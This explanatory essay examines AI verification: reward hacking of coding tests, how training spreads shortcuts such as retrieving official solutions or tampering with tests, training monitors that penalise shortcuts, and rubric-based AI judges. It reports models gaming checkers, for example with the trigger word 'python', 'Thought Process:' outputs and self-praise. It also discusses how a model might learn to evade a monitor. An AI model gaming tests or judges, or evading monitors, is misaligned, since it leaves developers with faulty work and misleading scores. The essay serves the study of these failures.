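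Such deliberate tricks were rare. In a more typical case, an agent built a database program with a separate piece of code for each type of request. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates, so they count this case too, though they accept that the agent wasn't trying to cheat. It may be better to call it ordinary bad engineering that the visible tests didn't detect, but either way, a developer who relies on those tests is left with a faulty program that passes them.

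Showing the agent more tests narrows the gap only on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The added tests helped where the agent could do the work but the original tests hadn't required it. Where the work was too hard for the agent, they made little difference or even widened the gap.

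### How training widens the gap

A flaw in a test may hardly matter when people use the test only to measure a model. Suppose a model takes a shortcut, such as finding the official solution online, in 4% of its attempts, and passes 72% of the time with the shortcut and 60% without it. Its score is about 60.5%, half a point higher than it would be without the shortcut, which is too small a difference to worry anyone comparing models.

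Now suppose its developer trains it on the same tests, using rounds in which it imitates its own passing attempts. Shortcuts are slightly more common among passing attempts than among all attempts, so each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 72/60 = 1.2. The odds start at 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. After 18 rounds they are 1.2^18 / 24, or about 1.1, so the model takes the shortcut in more than half of its attempts. After 30 rounds it does so in 91%. The test score has by then risen to 71%, even though the share of attempts that pass honestly has fallen from 58% to less than 6%.

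Real training is more complicated, and the honest method can also improve. If it began to pass more often than the shortcut, the same arithmetic would make the shortcut die out. But the starting figures are realistic. They come from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), in which the Qwen Team examined how one of its Qwen models behaved on its training tasks. The model retrieved solutions in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that involved tampering with the tests passed only 47% of the time, because the team had already blocked the easy ways to do it.

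The team then trained the model with and without a monitor. This program checked the record of each attempt for suspicious behaviour, such as opening the original patch on the web, and reduced the reward when it found any. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Passed the tests | Passed, no shortcut found | Passed with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the monitor | 68.8% | 40.2% | 28.6% |
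| Trained with the monitor | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.6% |

Someone who looked only at the tests would have picked the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer problems honestly. During its training, the pass rate stayed high while the number of honest solutions fell sharply. The monitor's figures also need caution, because "no shortcut found" is another proxy. A model trained to avoid the monitor's penalties might learn shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The Qwen Team tried to prevent this by having an AI reviewer look for new tricks throughout training and adding any it found to the monitor's list.

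Teaching a model good values beforehand may not solve the problem either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment in which "character training", which is meant to instil rules or values, did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers gave models this training, then trained them on coding tasks with tests that were easy to cheat. They measured the effect on other tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests.

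Gasser and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law is harder to escape in AI than elsewhere, because benchmarks feed directly into the reward a model learns from. A teacher told to raise exam results has to decide how, and may refuse to teach only what is on the exam. Training involves no such decision, since it reinforces whatever passes the test. The argument is a little too sweeping, because careful developers keep the benchmarks they report separate from the tasks they train on. But if both use the same kind of test, a habit learned in training can still raise the benchmark score.

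### What tests catch and reviewers miss

Review still can't replace tests. As METR points out, anyone can quickly reuse a benchmark's tests on a new model without a person looking at the results. To add one more model to the March study, METR would have to pay maintainers to read dozens more patches. Tests also apply the same standard to every model, even if that standard is flawed, whereas a maintainer's strictness might vary from day to day.

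Tests and measurements also catch errors that reviewers miss. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at patches that AI agents wrote to make programs faster. Project members had merged 30 of them, but when the researchers timed the programs, only 18 patches delivered the intended improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Few people can tell from reading a patch how much time it will save, but this is easy to measure. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases these also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can show that a patch broke nothing but not that it made the program faster.

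*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found something similar for patches meant to tidy up code without changing what it does. Project members merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged patches introduced new problems that Pylint, an automatic checker of code quality, could detect, although they often removed old ones too. Another checker flagged possible security weaknesses introduced by some of the patches, which were merged without any visible discussion of security. An automatic warning doesn't prove that there is a real fault, and a maintainer may have good reason to ignore it, but she needs to see the warning to make that judgement.

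Some newer benchmarks therefore use both automatic tests and judgements of quality. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers write 150 tasks, along with tests and further criteria that an AI judge helps to apply. One of the automatic checks runs the agent's own tests on the old code and requires them to fail, which would expose tests like those 17.

One of their tasks asks for a new function that a program should use for all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's present output could tell this patch from a better one. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made correct use of the function a condition of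 passing, because he or she would have to deal with the consequences.

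## Do AI systems improve faster where answers can be checked?

Training reinforces whatever passes the test, so a cheap and accurate test should make a skill easy to train. Jason Wei turned this idea into a prediction in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

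- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A verifier can check a solution within seconds.
- It can check many solutions at the same time.
- Its verdicts closely follow the real quality of the solutions.
- It can rank several solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can instantly confirm that none of them overlap, and of any two solutions, the one with the smaller outer hexagon is better. Google's AlphaEvolve tackles such problems by generating and checking a huge number of guesses. A school essay does poorly on most of the five properties, since teachers take 15 minutes to grade one and then disagree about the grade.

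Wei's main evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of those benchmarks. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The solved benchmarks would therefore nearly all be checkable even if AI improved just as fast at other tasks. Naam (2026) makes a similar complaint about selection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A better test is Wei's prediction of a "jagged edge", where AI is much more capable at checkable tasks than at others.

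### How a check becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. If the score comes from an answer key, a set of tests or some other automatic verifier, researchers speak of *verifiable rewards*. A common method, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works like this for a maths problem:

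1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because its choice of words is partly random.
2. The verifier gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become slightly more probable and the others slightly less.

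Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The program repeats this for many thousands of problems.

The model can learn without being shown solutions, but it has to get some answers right. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one right answer in only about 8% of groups of eight. So a model won't learn quickly from problems far beyond its ability, even if the answers are easy to check.

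The verifier's errors directly affect training. If it wrongly accepts one of the six bad answers, three answers pass, and each, including the bad one, gets an advantage of +1.29. Grading by a teacher would be noisy and far too slow for the many thousands of answers that training needs. Developers can instead have an AI judge apply a rubric, but its scores can also have faults.

### METR's results on both kinds of task

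METR tested models on both kinds of work in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of checkable tasks. They usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks.

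The speed of this progress is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

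The models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

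The philosophy task may be easier to mark than it sounds. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. If the new task works the same way, a program can quickly compare a model's scores with the existing ratings, although those ratings rest on judgement. A developer could also train a model on them. The evaluation designs had no existing ratings to compare against, so somebody had to read each one.

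Even so, models have improved at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, Opus 5.5 is "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below" it. This improvement is consistent with none of the designs being useful, if a design can be competent but still not one that METR's researchers would want to run. Kinniment and colleagues also report progress on hard-to-score tasks generally. Whether this progress is slower than a doubling every 3.6 months is hard to say, because moving from below a bar to above it doesn't give a doubling time.

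Tests of a single model show a similar contrast. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. That was only one task, but it required the model to choose a measure of success, which it doesn't have to do when a verifier supplies one.

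*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives better evidence about speed. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all dominated by programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. However, it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs without external tools. A computer can score those programs automatically, so being easy to check did not guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this way of working, but it also has too little early data to rule out an acceleration.

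### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides the clearest evidence against a simple version of the verifier's law. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Few benchmarks with checkable answers could show much faster progress in 13 months, and the index relies on people to judge entire pieces of work.

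A defender of the law could reply that a program can check many parts of freelance work, such as whether a file opens or a spreadsheet adds up. Early agents may have failed mostly on these, and training with verifiable rewards would help. The judges can also compare the agent's work with a professional's, which helps somewhat, as an answer key would, and nobody has such a comparison when deciding which research question to pursue. Both points are reasonable, but they broaden the law so that a task counts as verifiable whenever parts of it are.

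### Success inside OpenAI

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed without help on tasks its own researchers give them. The estimate is 79% for tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users.

If success depended only on checkability, the order would probably be reversed. Monitoring a training run takes some judgement about whether the measurements look wrong as they arrive. Engineers can test serving code by timing it and comparing its outputs with those of the old version. But this test may need a large cluster of expensive machines, so it might not be fast or easy to run thousands of times at once. Monitoring may also be easier because, in a run where nothing goes wrong, an agent can succeed by reporting that all is well.

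The way OpenAI counts successes also limits what these figures can show. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and that OpenAI excluded tasks where the classifier could not determine what had really happened. If OpenAI did the same in November, the percentages leave out much of the work that is hardest to judge and mostly compare some checkable tasks with others.

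Success on this real work is rising quickly too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the unaided success rates for March and October:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers still supplied some of the judgement. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the longer group needed at least one human intervention in the six months before the September report.

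### Task length, training and transfer

Task length can't explain the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's, though it might explain why models do worse on judged tasks, which are often long. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. If its risk of failing is the same in every hour of work, it should complete 0.5^(3/27), or about 93%, of three-hour tasks. Even with a ten-hour horizon, it should complete 81%. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours.

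Something else about the tasks must therefore matter. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a definite test, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation she had last week. A person who knows OpenAI's code also works faster than a newcomer, so a task that takes her three hours may be harder than one that takes a METR tester three hours.

Naam emphasizes this gap. He compares horizons at 80% success instead of the usual 50%, and calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. The gap is real, but 80% is a demanding standard for messy work. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible or too vague, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam lists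 impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

Verifiable rewards are a more convincing explanation for the lead in programming and mathematics, because it is clear how they would produce it and Epoch AI found the acceleration where developers had used them most. But developers also chose those fields as targets. Customers pay for programming, so developers would have spent more money, data and attention on it anyway, and it would have progressed faster even with a mediocre verifier. WeirdML V2 provides weak evidence that the choice of target matters as well as the ease of checking.

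Newsroom America calls how far skills transfer from checkable work to judged work the central question. A model that has learned from programming to plan, notice its mistakes and try again may also do those things when it designs a brochure. Strong transfer could explain the Remote Labor Index results, but so could training directly on judged work with rubrics. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which happened. The evaluation designs suggest that transfer has limits, at least for now. Designing an evaluation involves a lot of programming, which models do very well, but METR's staff still found nothing they could use in the designs.

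### Progress that is hard to see

Judged work may also be improving faster than the scores suggest. Suppose the quality of an agent's projects follows a bell curve, and a project succeeds if it clears a fixed bar. A rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% then means the whole curve has moved up by about 1.7 standard deviations. An equal improvement before that would have raised the rate from 0.01% to 2.5%, which would have looked like almost no progress on the index. "None of the designs was useful" could likewise describe a model far below the bar or just below it.

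Unreliable judges also hide progress. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a fifth of good work and a fifth of bad work. If a model's true success rate rises from 40% to 50%, its measured rate rises only from 44% to 50%. The measured gain is six points instead of ten, so a tester needs nearly three times as many judgements to detect it. Judges can also overstate progress if models learn to make mediocre work look polished.

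AI systems can also be ahead on checkable work without the lead growing. In METR's study of software patches, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times as long when measured by tests as when measured by maintainers' decisions. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes between nine and ten months to grow by that factor. If the ratio stayed constant, performance as judged by maintainers would be less than a year behind and improving just as fast.

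There is stronger evidence that AI systems do better on checkable work than that this gap is growing. To find out whether it is growing, people would have to judge the same tasks that the tests score, over successive generations of models. METR's patch study did this for five models and found only weak signs of a widening gap. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

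## Can rubrics and AI judges turn a judgement into a check?

A teacher can make her marking easier to repeat by writing down what she is looking for before she reads any essays. A *rubric* is a list of such criteria, usually with a weight for each. It replaces the question "how good is this essay?" with several smaller questions, ideally ones with yes-or-no answers. The score is the share of the available points that the essay earns:

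score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose the rubric for the essay on the First World War gives 5 points for arguing that one cause mattered most, 3 for discussing the alliances between the powers, and 2 for answering a rival explanation. An essay that argues for one cause and answers a rival explanation, but ignores the alliances, scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7.

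Another pupil has seen the rubric. He writes that alliances mattered most because they drew everyone in, describes them for a page, and dismisses German ambition in a sentence. He then adds four pages of loosely related facts, several of them wrong. His essay meets all three criteria and scores 1.0, although most teachers would consider it the worse of the two essays. The teacher has applied the rubric correctly, because none of its criteria covers errors or padding.

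She could add a criterion that takes off 4 points for factual errors. The padded essay would then score (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6 and fall behind. But she has to think of the penalty beforehand, and next time the pupil can pad his essay with true but irrelevant facts.

### From criteria to a training reward

Experts write the best-known rubrics by hand. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics. Most developers can't afford expert-written criteria for every training question, so they often have a language model write them.

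Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They gave a model a question and a reference answer, and told it to write weighted criteria in four categories: essential (critical facts and safety checks), important (key reasoning), optional (style and extra depth) and pitfall (common mistakes). An AI judge then reads a new answer alongside the rubric. It can mark each criterion as met or not, and a program adds up the weights of those met. Alternatively, the judge can give one overall mark based on the whole rubric.

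The result takes the place of the 0 or 1 that an automatic verifier would supply in reinforcement learning. A graded score is useful when every answer in a group would fail a pass-or-fail test and so teach the model nothing, because a rubric can still rank the failures. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used this to train a model that rewrites questions as search queries:

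1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades.
2. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the query keeps the meaning of the question.
3. They compared an AI judge's scores with expert grades that they had held back.
4. They trained the model on a mixture of the judge's scores and an automatic measure of the search results.

Rewards differed within 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. The training questions had known answers, which the automatic measure used, so this wasn't quite a test of work without an answer key.

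Some criteria don't need a judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model never sees the correct value, since it might copy that instead of reading the answer. An AI judge handles only the remaining criteria. Any answer that fails an essential criterion scores 0, so meeting other criteria can't make up for a serious failure. Their models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models trained with automatic checks of the whole task.

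### A model that learned to please the rubric

A model trained against a rubric is like the pupil who has seen the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues examined what such a model learns. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge. As a better reference, they used a panel of three leading models from different companies, none of which was used in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

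Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of the apparent new progress came from the judge's leniency. Typically, the weak judge gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, for a claim that the answer only implied, or for text that was merely on the right topic. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

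Even a judge that applies the criteria well does not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

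The choice of criteria probably explains this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to correctness or the absence of something bad. People and models find it easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. A stronger judge applies each criterion more accurately, but it can't deduct points for padding if the rubric doesn't mention padding. Overall quality still fell much less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points against 2.26 on medical questions and 0.31 against 1.65 on science questions.

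The panel's verdict without the rubric isn't a definitive measure of quality either, because the judges were still AI models and they rated five named qualities, including conciseness, which amounts to a short rubric. A doctor might care more about completeness than they did, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and they didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested their explanation directly.

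*Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al., 2026) proposes a simple partial remedy, which is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't tune its answers to a fixed list. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best, and raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But this method can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore aims to repair the rubric before training begins.

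AI judges also do better when their rubrics are better written. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which human-written rubrics raised AI judges' accuracy by 27% on average over model-written ones. In another study they cite, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

### Biased judges and panels

AI judges have their own biases. They may favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because it resembles their own writing. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, since a tester can show each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. Judges' preference for their own style is harder to remove. Chen and colleagues point out that rewording the instructions won't remove it, because it comes from the judging model. Some other biases come from the layout of the scoring form,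 such as the order of the criteria, and changing the model won't remove those.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in training. The researchers trained the same small model five times with the same medical rubrics, changing only the judge. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. Several judges also encouraged long answers. With one of them, the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to 97% after. Adding a length penalty to the training with another judge, GPT-4o-mini, cut the average answer length by more than half without lowering the model's score.

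Liu and colleagues then trained with two judges at once, weighting each judge's rating by its confidence. A judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, but the researchers can also read the probability it assigns to each possible rating. If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4, their average ratings are 4 and 3, and their variances are 0 and 1. Confidence is defined as 1 / (1 + variance), so it is 1 for the first judge and ½ for the second. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + ½ × 3) / 1½ = 3.67, which is slightly closer to the more confident judge's rating than the plain average of 3.5 is.

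They also kept an answer from affecting training if its two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, by giving it the average reward of its group. The table shows the resulting scores on HealthBench.

| Judge or judges used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
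| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers discarded | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers discarded | 0.364 |

Adding a second judge did not help until Liu and colleagues discarded disputed answers, and it is unclear how well this result would hold up. On a smaller set of questions, cut-offs of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points gave scores of 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273, while discarding nothing gave 0.314. This erratic pattern suggests that luck strongly affects any single training run. On a science test, where they repeated the training five times, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that a disputed answer may be one where only one judge noticed a dangerous mistake, and discarding it loses that warning.

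Disagreement can reveal only the errors that judges don't share, and AI judges share many. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Averaging the scores of nine independent judges would cut noise of 6 points to 2, as with the nine teachers earlier, but averaging two would cut it only to 4.2. Adding more judges of the same kind will therefore soon stop helping.

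### Which errors training tolerates

Given all this, rubric training works surprisingly well with mediocre judges. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of AI judges, then had three leading models score the results. Models trained with the open model Gemma 4 26B as judge scored, on average, within 1 point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge available for each test, at about 1% of the estimated cost of grading with a leading model. Judges that agreed more closely with the leading models did not always produce better trained models.

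However, a way of choosing a judge that used even fewer resources lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the full set of HealthBench questions. With one very weak judge, the smallest model ended up well below where it had started. The researchers also picked Gemma after seeing how well it had done, so a developer who has to choose in advance will probably get somewhat worse results.

Simple arithmetic shows why training can survive a lot of mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones, entirely at random. A good answer then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so the signal is weaker but still favours good answers. Gupta and Joshi call this difference J:

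J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

In theory, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J reaches 0, and reverses when J is negative. They cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions, which lowered J to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts, so J alone doesn't determine whether a model learns.

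Random errors do limited harm because nothing the model writes can make them more likely. Systematic errors can do more harm because the model can learn to trigger them. For example, a judge might be always right except that it accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase, which the model uses in 1% of its answers. The judge is wrong at most 1% of the time, and J is close to 1. But a bad answer with that opening gets full marks, so training can make the phrase more common, just as it can spread shortcuts on coding tests, until every answer uses it and the judge accepts them all.

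Gupta and Joshi describe real cases of models learning to exploit errors in a checker or judge. In one experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of the tasks right, against 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. Another model's AI judge often accepted the opening of a reasoned argument, and 94% of that model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Models did not learn to exploit an error that led to false acceptance only half the time.

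In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed the same effect with rubrics by planting known biases in an AI judge. The judge added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise in an answer. In six of eight setups, the model began to exploit the bias after between 68 and 478 training steps. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. The model that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, whereas training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. In the other two setups, the model did not learn to exploit the bias, probably because the rewarded feature was too rare in its answers for training to reinforce.

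These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. Their judges' mistakes may have been mostly of a kind that the small models couldn't learn to cause in the time available. The researchers did not test for exploitable biases, and the leading models applied the same rubrics as the cheap ones, so the study couldn't reveal what the rubrics left out. A developer can use a cheaper judge, but should have someone read the trained model's answers without the rubric, because a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers before training is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers the model later learns to write.

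### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge can also compare an answer with a good example instead of a list of criteria. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (February 2026) asked 11 open models to choose the better of two answers. With a basic prompt, the models chose the answer that people preferred 72.3% of the time. With a reference answer written by the stronger model GPT-4o and detailed instructions for using it, they did so 79.1% of the time. Either one alone helped much less. A better prompt without a reference gave 73.7%, and a reference with little guidance gave 74.0%.

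References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Weak judges improved the most. Llama-3-8B improved by 17 points, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved by less than one point.

The better judging also helped in training. Shi and colleagues had two small models judge their own answers and learn from the verdicts. The models scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher on two general benchmarks when trained with references than without them. The gain was large for programming and mathematics, but for one of the models it was smaller for creative tasks. That makes sense if a reference works as a loose answer key, because good solutions to a programming problem tend to resemble each other more than good short stories do. The instructions also tell the judge to discourage material that goes beyond the reference. This would catch the pupil's four pages of padding,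 but it might also penalise a good point missing from the reference.

### Choosing the criteria and the weights

The two teachers who gave the same essay 64 and 70 would probably give closer marks with a shared rubric. They could also see which criteria they still disagreed on, and a pupil could challenge the verdict on a single criterion. The benchmark *MKA* showed that experts agree almost perfectly when the criteria are definite enough. But to write the rubric, the teachers would have to decide how many points originality is worth, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

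Small changes in the weights can reverse a result. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an essay that only argues for one cause ties at 0.5 with an essay that only discusses the alliances and answers a rival explanation. The first essay wins with weights of 6, 2 and 2 but loses with weights of 4, 3 and 3. A grader can't work out which weights are right by reading the essays more carefully.

Splitting the judgement into separate criteria may be a mistake for some work. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal tasks in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while comparing the pieces two at a time gave 0.91. The criteria did not capture what experts recognised as better legal work when they saw two examples together.

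Whoever writes the rubric can therefore greatly influence the verdicts without attracting much notice. Chen and colleagues also describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric reduced AI judges' accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9%, while their results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, a rubric is written down, so people can dispute it. A pupil who gets 64 can use the rubric to argue that the alliances deserved fewer points, whereas without one the pupil could only ask the teacher to read the essay again.

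## Is checking easier than doing when there is no answer key?

A teacher can write a rubric for an essay on the First World War because she knows more about the subject than her pupils do. People who supervise AI increasingly have to judge work done by systems that know more than they do. Whether they can do this depends partly on whether judging work takes less skill than producing it.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that checking is generally easier than doing, even without an answer key. He was defending a plan to have AI systems do most alignment research (research on making AI pursue what people intend) while people focus on evaluating the results. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he points out that football spectators can tell who is winning, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees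 than the employees spend working, and Leike thinks promotions would be essentially random if those assessments didn't work. He also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in the pills without a laboratory, so poor products often flood the market.

Of Leike's examples, peer review at NeurIPS is the closest to alignment research. Writing a paper takes more than a thousand hours and reviewing it takes about twelve, yet two committees reviewing the same papers in a 2021 experiment agreed on 77% of them, more than chance would explain. Leike also cites their 94% agreement about which papers deserved a talk or spotlight, but this is almost no further evidence, because the committees chose so few papers that random picks would have produced about the same agreement.

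### The program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. He thinks people get the idea that it is from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition, and that these problems are a poor guide to others. His counterexample is writing a program that halts. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

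Even some short programs are hard to judge. Suppose a program tries the odd numbers in order and stops when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. It halts only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have struggled for centuries to determine whether one does.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied in the comments that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible program. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is very hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the person who requested it can ask for a taller one. They can also reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

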